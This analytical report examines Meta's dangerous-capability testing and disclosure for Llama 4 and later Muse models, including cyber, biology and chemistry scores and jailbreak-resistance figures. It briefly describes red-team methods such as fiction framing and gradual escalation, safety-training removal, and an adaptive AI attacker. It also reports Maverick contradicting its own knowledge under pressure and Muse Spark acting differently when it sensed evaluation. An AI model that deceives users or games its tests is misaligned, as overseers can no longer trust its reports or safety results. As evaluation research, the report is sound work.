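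Nobody has verified the post. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's vice-president for generative AI, replied that claims of training on test sets were "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in an interview published in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had raised its scores by running different models on different tests (Slashdot, *'Results Were Fudged'*). He was leaving to launch his own AI company (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*), so he was no longer speaking for Meta. But Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta itself later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

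LeCun and Al-Dahle could both be right, because choosing the best model for each benchmark is different from training a model on the answers. But LeCun spoke of several benchmarks, which goes beyond the LMArena episode and raises the question of whether all the scores Meta published at launch came from the models people could download. Outsiders can check most of those scores by running the same public benchmarks on the released weights.

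### What the dispute implies about the safety tests

The leaderboard entry shows that Meta was willing to promote a result from one version of a model while releasing another. The same mismatch could exist in the weapons and cyber tests, because Meta doesn't disclose which version it tested, so readers now have a reason not to assume it was the released one. None of this shows that Meta manipulated a safety test or that the safety testers had any part in the leaderboard entry.

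Outright manipulation is less likely for the safety tests than for the LMArena leaderboard, because a high place on LMArena brought publicity and an unpublished safety score brought none. Anyone at Meta who falsified a safety test would mainly have deceived the company's own leaders, who had to decide whether to release the model and would have been blamed if it had helped someone cause a disaster. Half-hearted testing is harder to rule out. Evidence of dangerous abilities could have delayed the release, so the testers had no commercial reason to look very hard for them.

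Outsiders could also discover a problem more easily with the LMArena score than with the cyber tests. LMArena could compare the two versions of Maverick within days because Meta had published both the score and the weights. Meta published no score for the cyber tests, so nobody could make a similar comparison. The dispute is therefore a good reason not to rely much on Meta's cyber conclusion without the supporting results, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion was false.

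### The case for a short card

Meta doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it wrote so little about these risks. Its replies in April 2025 were about benchmarks. Any defence of the card therefore has to draw on Meta's general position on openness and the circumstances of the release, but that defence is stronger than critics usually allow.

Outsiders can test Maverick for themselves. A university laboratory can download it, train away its refusals, connect it to any tools and publish the results without asking Meta. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this with Claude, so even readers of Anthropic's 122-page card have to trust the company about what the model can do without its safeguards. On this view, releasing the model was more valuable to the public than a report. LMArena's quick retest of Maverick is a good example.

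But LMArena only needed people to vote on chatbots' answers. Few outsiders can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and their results would come too late to affect the release. Even a perfect test of the model's abilities wouldn't show what Meta knew at the time. Meta may have found that Maverick was useless to an attacker, or it may have found something worrying and decided that the risk was acceptable.

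Stanford CRFM considered the same argument on a harmless subject. One of its indicators is whether the developer discloses how much time and computation the model needs for a given task. The answer recorded for Meta is that the weights are available and "any developer can benchmark inference". Stanford CRFM gave no point for this because it was assessing what the developer had disclosed, not what others could find out.

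**Details could help attackers.** If Meta had reported that Maverick gave poor advice on obtaining a toxin but was good at working out why a culture had died, it would have shown attackers where the model was worth using. Meta had more reason to be discreet than Anthropic or OpenAI, which could publish the same finding and then block such questions on their closed models, because it had no way to block them on other people's computers.

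This is a good argument for withholding a breakdown of the results by task, but not for withholding everything. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI published results from 100 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, university and professional level. Google DeepMind reported on 13 challenges from Hack The Box, among others, and released its cyber tests for anyone to use. Anthropic disclosed that it had run an uplift trial on acquiring bioweapons.

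Meta's own record also counts against the argument. In the Llama 3 paper, it described several ways its red team had got round the model's safeguards, such as presenting a harmful request as fiction or escalating gradually over a long conversation. Those details are more useful to someone with bad intentions than an overall score. Meta also published scores for Maverick in September 2025, so it evidently didn't think such figures were too dangerous to release.

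The argument that withholding detail prevents misuse is weakest for the topics Meta covered least. Stating that Llama 4 gave no significant uplift with chemical or biological weapons would not have helped anyone make one. A less capable model would also have left Meta with less dangerous information to withhold.

Better models were already available. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article about the launch, notes that even the much larger Behemoth, in an early version, trailed OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on several benchmarks. Attackers could already download R1. If Scout and Maverick added little to what R1 offered, a long report on their dangers would have taken Meta's experts a lot of time and told the public little of practical use. That time would have been better spent on the next, more capable model.

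This argument is persuasive as a case that Llama 4 was probably safe to release, but less persuasive as a reason for saying so little, because Meta could have made the point in a sentence. Meta tested "peer models" alongside Llama 4, so it may have had the figures it needed. Such a sentence would have been awkward next to a launch post that called these "our most advanced models yet", but that is a commercial concern rather than a safety one.

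The comparison with R1 is also incomplete. The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous capability evaluations from DeepSeek, so readers could not judge how dangerous Llama 4 was from the fact that it was weaker than R1. If R1 gave attackers significant help, a slightly weaker model might do so too. Llama 4 would then have added little to the total risk, which is what Meta's framework measures, but it would not have been harmless. Readers would have needed test results for at least one of the two models to know whether this was the case.

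### Did Meta break a promise?

The last argument for the card is that Meta had never promised anything longer. In the framework, Meta said only that it planned to keep publishing "relevant information". Even a short model card can provide that, so Meta kept its promise, at least read literally.

A critic could reply that to "keep" publishing such information means publishing about as much as before, and that Meta published far less for Llama 4 than for Llama 3. This is a fair reading of what the framework led people to expect, but wording that loose is very hard to breach. The defence succeeds mainly because the promise was so weak, which is more a criticism of the framework than a justification of the card.

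The framework's commitments about Meta's internal process are firmer. Meta may have followed all of them for Llama 4, but the card contains no evidence either way.

The critics have a stronger case under the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which Meta and the other signatories promised "public transparency" about how they were putting their thresholds into practice. Meta published its thresholds on time. Two months later it released its first major Llama models under them without stating whether it had found the models to be below the thresholds.

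The signatories at Seoul didn't explicitly agree to publish a finding for every model, and Meta could argue that its framework and a card outlining the tests were transparent enough. The fairest verdict is that Meta complied with the wording of its own framework but fell short of what it had led governments to expect at Seoul.

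## The Llama 4 Maverick test results Meta published in September 2025

On 24 September 2025, less than six months after releasing Llama 4, Meta published chemical, biological and cyber test scores for Maverick in its preparedness report for another model, Code World Model (CWM). Meta reissued the report in May 2026. CWM is an open-weight model that Meta built to write code and reason about what code does when it runs. To judge CWM's risk, Meta ran the same tests on CWM and on three models that anyone could already download: Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

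Meta doesn't say whether it ran any of these tests on Llama 4 before releasing it in April. It probably produced the scores later, because it tested all four models in the same set-up, and the team responsible belongs to Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta created in summer 2025. The scores are therefore evidence of what Maverick can do, but not of what Meta knew when it released the model. The report doesn't include Scout, which is the weaker model and would probably have scored no higher than Maverick.

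### How Meta ran the tests

Meta used the settings each developer recommended and let every model write up to 65,536 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for reasoning. It also ran ordinary benchmarks on the three comparison models to check that its test environment had not reduced their performance.

For the hacking tasks, Meta connected each model to a command line and a Python interpreter. A program ran the model's commands and returned the results. Each model had ten 15-minute attempts at each task, and Meta counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This setup is much closer to an attacker's situation than Meta's 2024 exploitation tests were. For biology and chemistry, Meta averaged each model's answers over repeated runs and calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals.

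Meta put more effort into getting good results from CWM than from Maverick. It tried six system prompts on CWM for the biology questions, which changed the scores by up to five percentage points, and did not report doing the same for the other models. This is sensible for testing whether CWM is more capable than the others, but Maverick's scores could be slightly low as a result.

Meta did not retrain any model to remove refusals or add harmful skills. It also excluded tasks too long for CWM and tasks with images, so the tests did not cover Maverick's ability to process images.

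Besides testing for catastrophic risks, Meta measured honesty under pressure, for which its framework has no threshold. Maverick contradicted its own knowledge in about half of the scenarios where the testers could establish what it knew. The figure for gpt-oss-120b was about 13 per cent.

### Hacking results

| Test | Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | CWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber, multiple-choice questions | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
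| Cybench challenges solved, out of 40 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Hack The Box machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hack The Box intermediate steps, average | 54.2% | 53.7% | 41.9% | 41.0% |
| Exploitation tasks solved, out of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone cause harm. Maverick scored highest on the cyber questions, although its lead over Qwen3-Coder was within the margin of error. It did much worse when it had to use such knowledge.

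Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional-level competitions, in subjects such as cryptography and web security. Maverick solved six of the 14 easy challenges, none of the 18 medium ones and one of the eight hard ones. The organisers' difficulty ratings reflect how quickly people solved the challenges, so a challenge rated hard may be easier for a model.

In the tests on the ten Hack The Box practice machines, Meta told the models a good deal about each target, including the kinds of flaw it contained and the steps to complete. If a model failed a step, Meta gave it the correct result and let it try the next one. For example, if a model couldn't find the vulnerable part of a website, Meta would name that part, and the model could still earn credit for writing the attack. Maverick completed 54.2 per cent of the steps on average, counting its best attempt at each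 machine, but never gained full control of any machine.

These two results are consistent. If a machine takes six steps and a model has a 54 per cent chance of completing each one, it has about a 2.5 per cent chance of completing all six unaided. The zero is more relevant to the framework's first cyber outcome, a fully automated attack on a well-defended network. The 54.2 per cent is more relevant to a person working with the model, because a hacker may need help with only one step. Maverick had the highest average of the four models on this measure, but Meta did not test whether people would benefit from using it.

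Meta used 12 exploitation tasks of its own, which it has kept private. A model had to find a flaw in how a program handles memory and, in most tasks, use it to run code on a remote computer. Maverick solved one easy task. Meta says the four models failed because they struggled with long sequences of steps, guessed too often when a debugger would have helped, and could not go beyond well-known techniques.

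The results are reassuring. Maverick couldn't take over any of the ten practice machines, even with hints, which supports what Meta wrote in the Llama 4 card about catastrophic cyber outcomes. But ten machines is a small sample. If they are typical of a larger set, Maverick could still be able to compromise up to about 26 per cent of that set, at 95 per cent confidence. Meta acknowledges that better tools might have produced higher scores and that it did not test the models on a realistic company network.

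Meta was wrong to treat the Cybench results as evidence of the limits of "frontier LLMs", since it had tested only open-weight models. Maverick's score of 17.5 per cent was low even for 2025. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, a summary of tests by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, reports that the top Cybench score rose from 25 to 40 per cent in the year to autumn 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* records that Anthropic's Mythos later became the first model to complete every task.

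### Biology and chemistry results

Maverick did far better on biology, at least when it could choose from a list of answers. The figures are percentages, and the margins for Maverick are 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Test | Human experts | Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | CWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33.0 | 41.8 ± 6.7 | 38.5 | 47.4 | 32.7 |
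| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31.0 | 39.4 ± 8.6 | 33.2 | 48.1 | 31.2 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.0 | 27.3 ± 7.4 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 23.8 |
| WMDP-Bio | Not given | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 83.2 | 86.3 | 78.1 |
| WMDP-Chem | Not given | 76.5 ± 4.2 | 65.9 | 73.3 | 64.6 |
| BioLP-Bench | Not given | 15.9 ± 2.6 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 17.7 |
| Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, one correct answer | Not given | 71.8 ± 6.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 | 69.5 |
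| Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, several correct answers | Not given | 40.7 ± 8.8 | 35.2 | 42.2 | 28.7 |
| Meta BioProtocol Proxy | Not given | 46.0 ± 4.8 | 51.0 | 50.3 | 43.6 |

The first three tests come from the biosecurity group SecureBio, which made the virology and pathogen tests with the Center for AI Safety. They cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed. A question can have several correct answers, so guessing works much less well than on an ordinary multiple-choice test. The pathogen test covers organisms that experts chose because someone might use them as weapons, including influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another model's results on the test.

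Maverick scored higher than the human experts on all three tests. Its interval for molecular biology, 35.1 to 48.5 per cent, is wholly above the experts' 33.0, so that difference is statistically clear on its own. The other two are not, because their intervals include the experts' scores: 30.8 to 48.0 per cent against 31.0 for human pathogens, and 19.9 to 34.7 against 22.0 for virology. But the human pathogens interval starts only 0.2 of a percentage point below the experts' score, and Maverick scored higher on all three, so it probably did at least as well as the experts on this kind of question.

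The experts' scores are less certain than they appear in Meta's tables. Meta lists them with a margin of error of zero, although they come from a limited number of people answering questions in their own fields. For virology, Meta used only the 101 questions without images and doesn't specify whether the experts' score covers the same ones. The virologists were still a demanding comparison because they could use the internet, as Ho and Berg (2025) note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

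Maverick and the three other models scored below experts on all but one part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks such as working with DNA sequences and finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. The exception asks about findings in particular scientific papers, and the models matched or beat the experts there only when they had a tool that searched a library containing those papers. Meta presents these results only in a chart.

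Ho and Berg argue that the virology test is considerably more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. Its questions require practical know-how that people can't easily look up. LAB-Bench's designers wrote its protocol questions by inserting errors into published protocols, but a real attacker could read the correct version. WMDP often resembles a science quiz. If Ho and Berg are right, Maverick's weaker results on LAB-Bench don't offset its stronger ones in virology, and its 86.4 per cent on WMDP-Bio adds little evidence that it is dangerous.

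BioLP-Bench is a useful check because it isn't multiple choice. The model reads a laboratory protocol and must find the mistake that would make the experiment fail, ignoring harmless changes. Maverick succeeded less than one time in six. Meta gives no score for human experts, but according to the summary of Concordia AI's tests, four other models had beaten human experts by autumn 2025. An amateur would need the model to explain why an experiment failed, and Maverick may be much worse at that than at recognising a good explanation.

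Meta developed its two proxy tests with the consultancy Frontier Design Group and outside experts. They identified laboratory work an attacker would need to do to acquire, produce and process a biological agent, then wrote questions about less harmful organisms with similar properties. The BioKnowledge test has 300 questions on practical skills and failed experiments, and the BioProtocol test has 400 on correcting and completing protocols.

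These tests match the framework's threat scenarios better than any of the public tests, but Meta didn't publish scores for human experts or amateurs, so readers can't tell whether 71.8 per cent is impressive. Meta was already working with experts and could have asked others to answer some of the questions.

Meta's only chemistry test was WMDP-Chem, a set of 408 multiple-choice questions, although the framework's first chemical and biological outcome includes chemical weapons. Maverick scored 76.5 per cent, the highest of the four models, but that score is almost no evidence of whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

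By 2026, closed models had moved well ahead on the practical tests. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* reports virology scores of 46.9 to 51.9 per cent for four of them. On WMDP-Bio the same models scored about 88 to 90 per cent, only slightly above Maverick, because that test leaves little room for improvement.

### What the biology scores indicate about uplift

None of these tests measures uplift directly. Ho and Berg write that a poor score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a good score is "highly ambiguous".

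A model could match experts on the virology test and still be of limited help to an amateur. A specialist wrote each question and included the relevant details, while an amateur might not realise that the colour of a culture mattered. Following advice takes manual skill, and some people who doubt that AI will lead to biological attacks consider the lack of it the main obstacle. Attackers also need equipment and materials, which are expensive and hard to obtain discreetly.

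But CB 1 in the framework concerns people with low or moderate skills, who lack, among other things, an experienced colleague who can explain why an experiment failed. Ho and Berg think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of manual skill. They also think that models matching experts in virology lends some credibility to the idea that models could help amateurs, though they are wary of inferring uplift from multiple-choice tests.

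Maverick's biology results are therefore much harder to interpret than its hacking results. They neither show that the model is dangerous nor rule out significant uplift. If Meta saw similar scores in April 2025, it needed a further argument to rate the model's risk as moderate. It could have run an uplift study, or argued that attackers already had equally good models.

### Comparing CWM with models already available

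For CWM, Meta made the second argument. It found that CWM performed "at or below" the level of similar open-weight models and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to increase the risk beyond "the current ecosystem baseline". It therefore rated CWM as moderate risk. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of test a relative capability assessment and lists it among the types developers commonly use.

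The argument follows from how the framework measures uplift. It makes sense for a single release, because someone who can already download gpt-oss-120b gains little from a weaker model. Meta was also right to compare CWM only with open-weight models.

Poor elicitation also distorts relative tests less than tests of whether a model lacks a dangerous ability. If Meta's basic tools halved every model's score on Cybench, the scores would understate what the models can do, but the ranking would still be correct. Poor elicitation can still distort the ranking, however, because better methods help some models more than others, as Glazunov and Brand found.

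A relative test inherits any mistake in the baseline. Suppose a developer releases an open model that doubles the number of people able to grow a dangerous bacterium, and the developer's tests miss this. Every later model that is equally helpful would pass a relative test, and nobody would discover the original error.

Maverick is part of the baseline for CWM, but Meta has never published the assessment on which it based Maverick's release. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg also knew of no information from Alibaba about whether it had tested any of its models for biological risk. Meta's report doesn't explain why it is acceptable for CWM to be as capable as the baseline models.

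The problem makes little difference to the conclusion here. Without Maverick, CWM would still score below the best remaining model on every test for which Meta gives figures, except the practice machines that no model fully compromised. Even against gpt-oss-120b alone, CWM leads in the main results only on WMDP-Cyber, by 63.6 per cent to 61.4, and that difference is within the margin of error. OpenAI had published test results for gpt-oss-120b, including tests after malicious retraining, so Meta could have avoided much of the objection by relying on that model.

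The same comparison doesn't justify the release of Maverick. Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder in July 2025 and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August, months after Llama 4 came out in April. To show that Maverick added little risk when it was released, Meta would have had to compare it with models that were already available, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but the report includes neither.

### The objection about retraining

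Meta says it did not retrain the models because it assumed that a malicious user "is not an expert in large language model development". This is a poor assumption for open weights, because an expert can remove the refusals once and publish the altered weights for any amateur to download. Meta's own reference list includes a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov on removing Llama 3's safety training "in minutes".

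How much this affects Maverick's scores depends on the kind of retraining. Retraining Maverick not to refuse would have barely changed its scores on the written biology and chemistry tests, because it refused none of the questions in the versions without tools. Many of the questions concern harmless organisms or ordinary laboratory problems, so they don't look like requests for help with a weapon.

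Safety training could have made more difference to the hacking tasks. Meta noticed that models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a challenge instead of attempting it, and thought that safety training might be the cause. It mentions this behaviour specifically for gpt-oss-120b on Cybench, and publishes no refusal rates for any model on the hacking tasks. Meta could have checked the cause without much extra work, since in 2024 it had tested versions of Llama 3 that had no safety training.

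Retraining can also add abilities. Someone could train Maverick on virology papers or records of successful attacks, and its scores might rise well above those Meta published. Meta could reasonably reply that an attacker could do the same to the other open-weight models, leaving CWM's relative position unchanged, but this assumes that all the models would improve by about the same amount. Meta acknowledges that including malicious retraining would have made its cyber tests more comprehensive and says it plans to do so in future.

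### Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers have also found Maverick weak at hacking. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani et al., 2025) tested seven models on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, using a system in which several copies of a model divide up the work and counting only the first attempt. Maverick solved four challenges, the fewest of any model, and none in cryptography, forensics or exploiting compiled programs. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38.

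One of the other models, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, solved 11 of the 50. The gap between that and Maverick's four could be partly luck. But anyone could already download this version of DeepSeek V3 when Meta released Llama 4, so the comparison is more relevant to that release than anything else in the CWM report. It suggests that Maverick gave attackers no new ability to automate this kind of hacking.

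*BountyBench* (2025) tested ten systems, one of which ran on Maverick, on 40 flaws in real software. Companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. In one task, the system received a full report of a flaw and had up to three attempts to exploit it. The seven systems that the researchers built themselves, including the one that ran on Maverick, succeeded on between 17.5 and 67.5 per cent of the flaws, so Maverick must have exploited at least seven of the 40.

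That is a more worrying result than Maverick's performance on the practice machines, because criminals often exploit known flaws that companies have been slow to fix. It is less relevant to Cyber 2, which concerns unknown flaws. When the systems had to find a flaw with no information about it, the best succeeded only 12.5 per cent of the time.

For chemistry and biology, the outside evidence mostly concerns refusals. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SoSBench*, sent 26 general-purpose models 3,000 harmful requests based on hazards listed in laws, regulations and safety standards, with 500 requests in each of six subjects. Another AI model judged whether each answer broke a set of safety policies. The results include Scout:

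| Share of answers that broke the policies | Biology | Chemistry | All six subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 28.8% | 23.8% | 34.8% |
| Scout | 48.8% | 43.6% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 59.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 85.6% | 60.0% | 79.8% |

Scout gave forbidden answers to biology requests about 1.7 times as often as Maverick, so Maverick's record of refusing is a poor guide to Scout's. This matters mainly to businesses that offer Scout as a chatbot. The chemistry requests focus on explosives, so the results provide little information about chemical weapons.

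The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports that Maverick scored 0.71 out of 1 on another broad safety test, compared with 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.48 for DeepSeek R1. Maverick's lowest category score, 0.55, was for system and operational risks, which include requests for help with attacking computers.

Independent tests of what Llama 4 can do in biology, as opposed to what it refuses to do, are much harder to find. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers four Llama 3 models but neither Scout nor Maverick. The lab tested 18 models in July 2025 on subjects that included fixing biological protocols and knowledge of dangerous chemicals, and it could not rule out that most of them needed stronger safeguards.

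## Meta's risk reports of 2026 and the disclosure laws now in force

A year after releasing Llama 4, Meta adopted a new safety policy and began publishing long risk reports. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced the framework of February 2025. The next day Meta announced Muse Spark, the closed model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) promised reports explaining the company's risk assessments, decisions and "where our evaluations fell short". It said the same standards would apply to open and closed models.

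### What the new framework changed

Meta kept its outcomes-led approach and the six cyber, chemical and biological outcomes, but widened some of them. Cyber 1 now covers any target whose security is "typical for that class of environment", so a cheap attack on hospitals with ordinary security could count if it caused large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

Meta also added a loss of control domain, where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and can't feasibly regain that ability. Its two outcomes are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in use. A model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested could cause the first.

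The main standard for high and critical risk is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. This is a much lower bar than uniquely enabling the scenario, the 2025 test for critical risk. The consequences have changed too:

| Level | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Continue only if safeguards bring the risk within acceptable levels |
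| High | Do not release | Release only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate | Release | Release |

The new consequences are less permissive in practice than they look from the risk labels alone. In 2025, Meta could already resume work on a critical model once it had found adequate safeguards. It now assigns the risk level before applying safeguards, so a model can be rated high and still be released to the public.

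Meta has partly fixed a problem with its baseline, which rose with each rival's release and so made the next model look safer. In the cyber scenarios, it now compares a model with what attackers could do "absent Frontier AI capabilities". But Meta still defines an uplift study as one in which the control group has existing AI models, so it could still end up making the old comparison in its tests.

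For cyber risk, Meta now publishes numbers. It begins with simple hacking challenges, each involving one target and few defences. If a model solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category, given ten attempts per challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower. A model that does better is provisionally high-risk until Meta has tested it on harder tasks, such as attacking a network of several computers. One end-to-end success on such a network, without setting off the standard alarms, is Meta's example of a result that would confirm the high rating. (In one sentence Meta states the 75 per cent rule backwards, but the rest of the passage makes the intention clear.)

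Meta has now committed to training a model further in the dangerous subject before releasing its weights, to estimate the most the model could do in an attacker's hands. It had made no such commitment in 2025, and did no such retraining for the Maverick scores it published that September.

The framework also commits Meta to publishing a preparedness report for every frontier release, open or closed, "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". Each report must give the risk level, the test results, the reasons for the decision, details of elicitation, and the access that outside evaluators had. Meta may redact trade secrets and other information as the law allows, but it will explain its redactions where it safely can.

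A model now counts as frontier if it is reasonably likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than Meta's existing models. Maverick clearly beat Llama 3.1 on science and programming benchmarks, so Meta would probably have had to report on it under this definition, but the definition doesn't apply retroactively.

### How Meta rated Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long, and about 55 of those pages cover catastrophic risks. The rest covers resistance to manipulation, the model's general behaviour and content safety. The report is dated 28 April, 20 days after the model's launch.

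For chemical and biological risk, Meta began with tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. It included Maverick as a comparison in several of them:

| Test (scores in per cent) | Muse Spark | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 54.4 | 41.2 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7 | 26.1 |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in laboratory protocols | 87.3 | 64.7 |
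| SeqQA, analysing DNA sequences with software | 97.3 | 75.5 |
| WMDP-Bio | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| WMDP-Chem | 85.6 | 77.1 |
| BioDesign Tools, average of five tasks | 46.2 | 17.7 |

Maverick's results on the first three tests are close to those from September 2025. The last row adds new information because its five tasks require using biological design software, which the framework lists as an example capability in its scenarios about highly skilled groups. Maverick scored zero on three of the five tasks. This is modest evidence that it would have been little help to such a group, although Meta used a fairly simple set-up and better software might have raised the score.

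Meta then tested Muse Spark on what it calls bottlenecks, tasks that would otherwise stop a real attacker. It developed the tasks with the AI company Faculty and outside specialists. Fifteen concerned chemical threats, such as synthesis and purification, 16 concerned biological threats, and 13 concerned the practical side of an attack, such as planning and security. Meta used a version of the model with most of its safety training left out, and a prompt designed to overcome the remaining refusals. Another AI model marked the answers against experts' scoring guides. Meta classed an answer as "possibly enabling" if it averaged at least half the available points, and as "likely enabling" if it averaged 70 per cent.

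| Tasks rated at least "possibly enabling" | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Operational execution | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

Based on these results, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological threat scenario, so it rated the model high-risk before safeguards. Meta says the results are a lower bound because Muse Spark had no tools. But the scores could also be too high. Experts disagreed about which mistakes would make a plan fail, so Meta left these "critical failures" out of the scoring, and an answer could earn 70 per cent while containing a fatal error. The open-weight model in the table, which Meta does not name, also judged every answer, including its own.

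Anyone could already download a model that did about as well as Muse Spark on these tasks. Under the 2025 framework, Meta could therefore have argued that Muse Spark gave attackers little uplift over existing tools and was only moderate-risk. Meta doesn't compare the two frameworks this way, but the result suggests that the change of standard made a difference.

Meta applied its new thresholds when it rated Muse Spark's cyber risk. The model solved 79.0 per cent of the Cybench challenges within ten attempts, and 86.4 per cent of another 198 challenges. It therefore passed the 75 per cent mark and needed harder tests. The security company Irregular ran ten scenarios in which a model had to break into one computer and move on to others. Muse Spark completed none of them in 20 runs each, so Meta rated it moderate or lower for cyber risk.

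Irregular also tested Muse Spark on 27 individual attack steps, and it completed 19. Meta acknowledges that this could help an attacker who can manage the other steps. One of the framework's harder tests for Cyber 1 is whether a model can automate a step that currently holds attackers back. The moderate rating depends mainly on Muse Spark's inability to link the steps together, and Meta arguably gave too little weight to how much the model could help human hackers.

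To reduce the chemical and biological risk, Meta trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests and added filters and monitoring to Meta AI. The finished product refused 98.0 per cent of harmful requests on BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, above the framework's minimum of 80 per cent. It refused at least 92.6 per cent when Meta added standard tricks for getting round refusals. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower.

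These tricks were fixed templates and did not adapt as a determined attacker would. In a separate test, an AI attacker that adjusted its approach over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6 per cent of the time. That test covered forbidden requests in general, not weapons specifically, and used the model without Meta AI's filters, but it makes the refusal figures less reassuring.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, also tested Muse Spark and found the highest rate of awareness of being evaluated that Apollo had observed in any model. In a follow-up, Meta found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of them tests of dangerous capabilities.

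Long reports contain mistakes too, and publishing the figures lets readers find them. Meta writes that Muse Spark was on par with or better than its peers on all but one of the biological design tasks. But Meta's chart shows Muse Spark behind three other models on a second task, identifying the protein a virus uses to bind to a cell. Muse Spark scored 60 per cent, while the other three scored between 80 and 100.

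### Later Muse models

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (June 2026) covered a version in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. Meta repeated some of the science tests and the refusal tests and kept the same risk levels. It did not repeat the hacking tests, reasoning that people could use this version only through a chat window, without the tools that hacking requires. Meta relied on an inference instead of a test, but it stated the inference openly, so readers can judge it.

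A month later, in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta said it could no longer rule out high cyber risk before safeguards. Outside developers could connect this model to their own tools. It scored 92.9 per cent on Cybench with a single attempt, up from 65.4, and its average success rate on Irregular's multi-computer scenarios rose from zero to 0.5 per cent. Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower after adding refusals and monitoring, which it could do because it still controlled access to the model.

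In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card on another company's page, includes six chemical and biological scores and a rating of moderate or lower. Meta said Glimmer was too weak to count as frontier AI but that it had assessed the risk "as a matter of prudence". It inferred Glimmer's cyber risk level from Muse Spark's. For biology, it relied partly on the argument it had used for Code World Model, that larger open-weight models were already more capable. Glimmer scored 37.0 per cent on the virology test, well above Maverick's 26.1.

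Meta's card for Muse Wonder, a model for AI agents, followed in October. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and rated the remaining risk in all three domains as moderate or lower. Meta published these ratings before the full report, which it said would include more safety evaluations and be available "soon".

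### What Meta now discloses

| | Llama 4 card | Muse Spark report |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | None | Given for each domain, before and after safeguards |
| Chemical and biological finding | None | High risk before safeguards, with reasons |
| Tests and scores | No test named, no scores | Names, numbers of tasks and scores |
| Version tested | Not specified | The model, a version with little safety training, and the finished product |
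| Elicitation | Not described | Prompts, tools, attempts and time limits |
| Comparisons | Unnamed "peer models" | Mostly named models, and human experts on some tests |
| Outside testers | None named | Irregular and Apollo Research, among others |
| Who decided | Not stated | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |

Meta still withholds the bottleneck tasks and the full list of its safeguards, saying that publishing them would help attackers. The Muse Spark report also lists no uplift study with human participants among its chemical, biological or cyber tests. The short account of Llama 3 did describe this more direct kind of evidence.

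### Why Meta published more

Without an explanation from Meta, any answer is an inference from the timing and from which models got which treatment.

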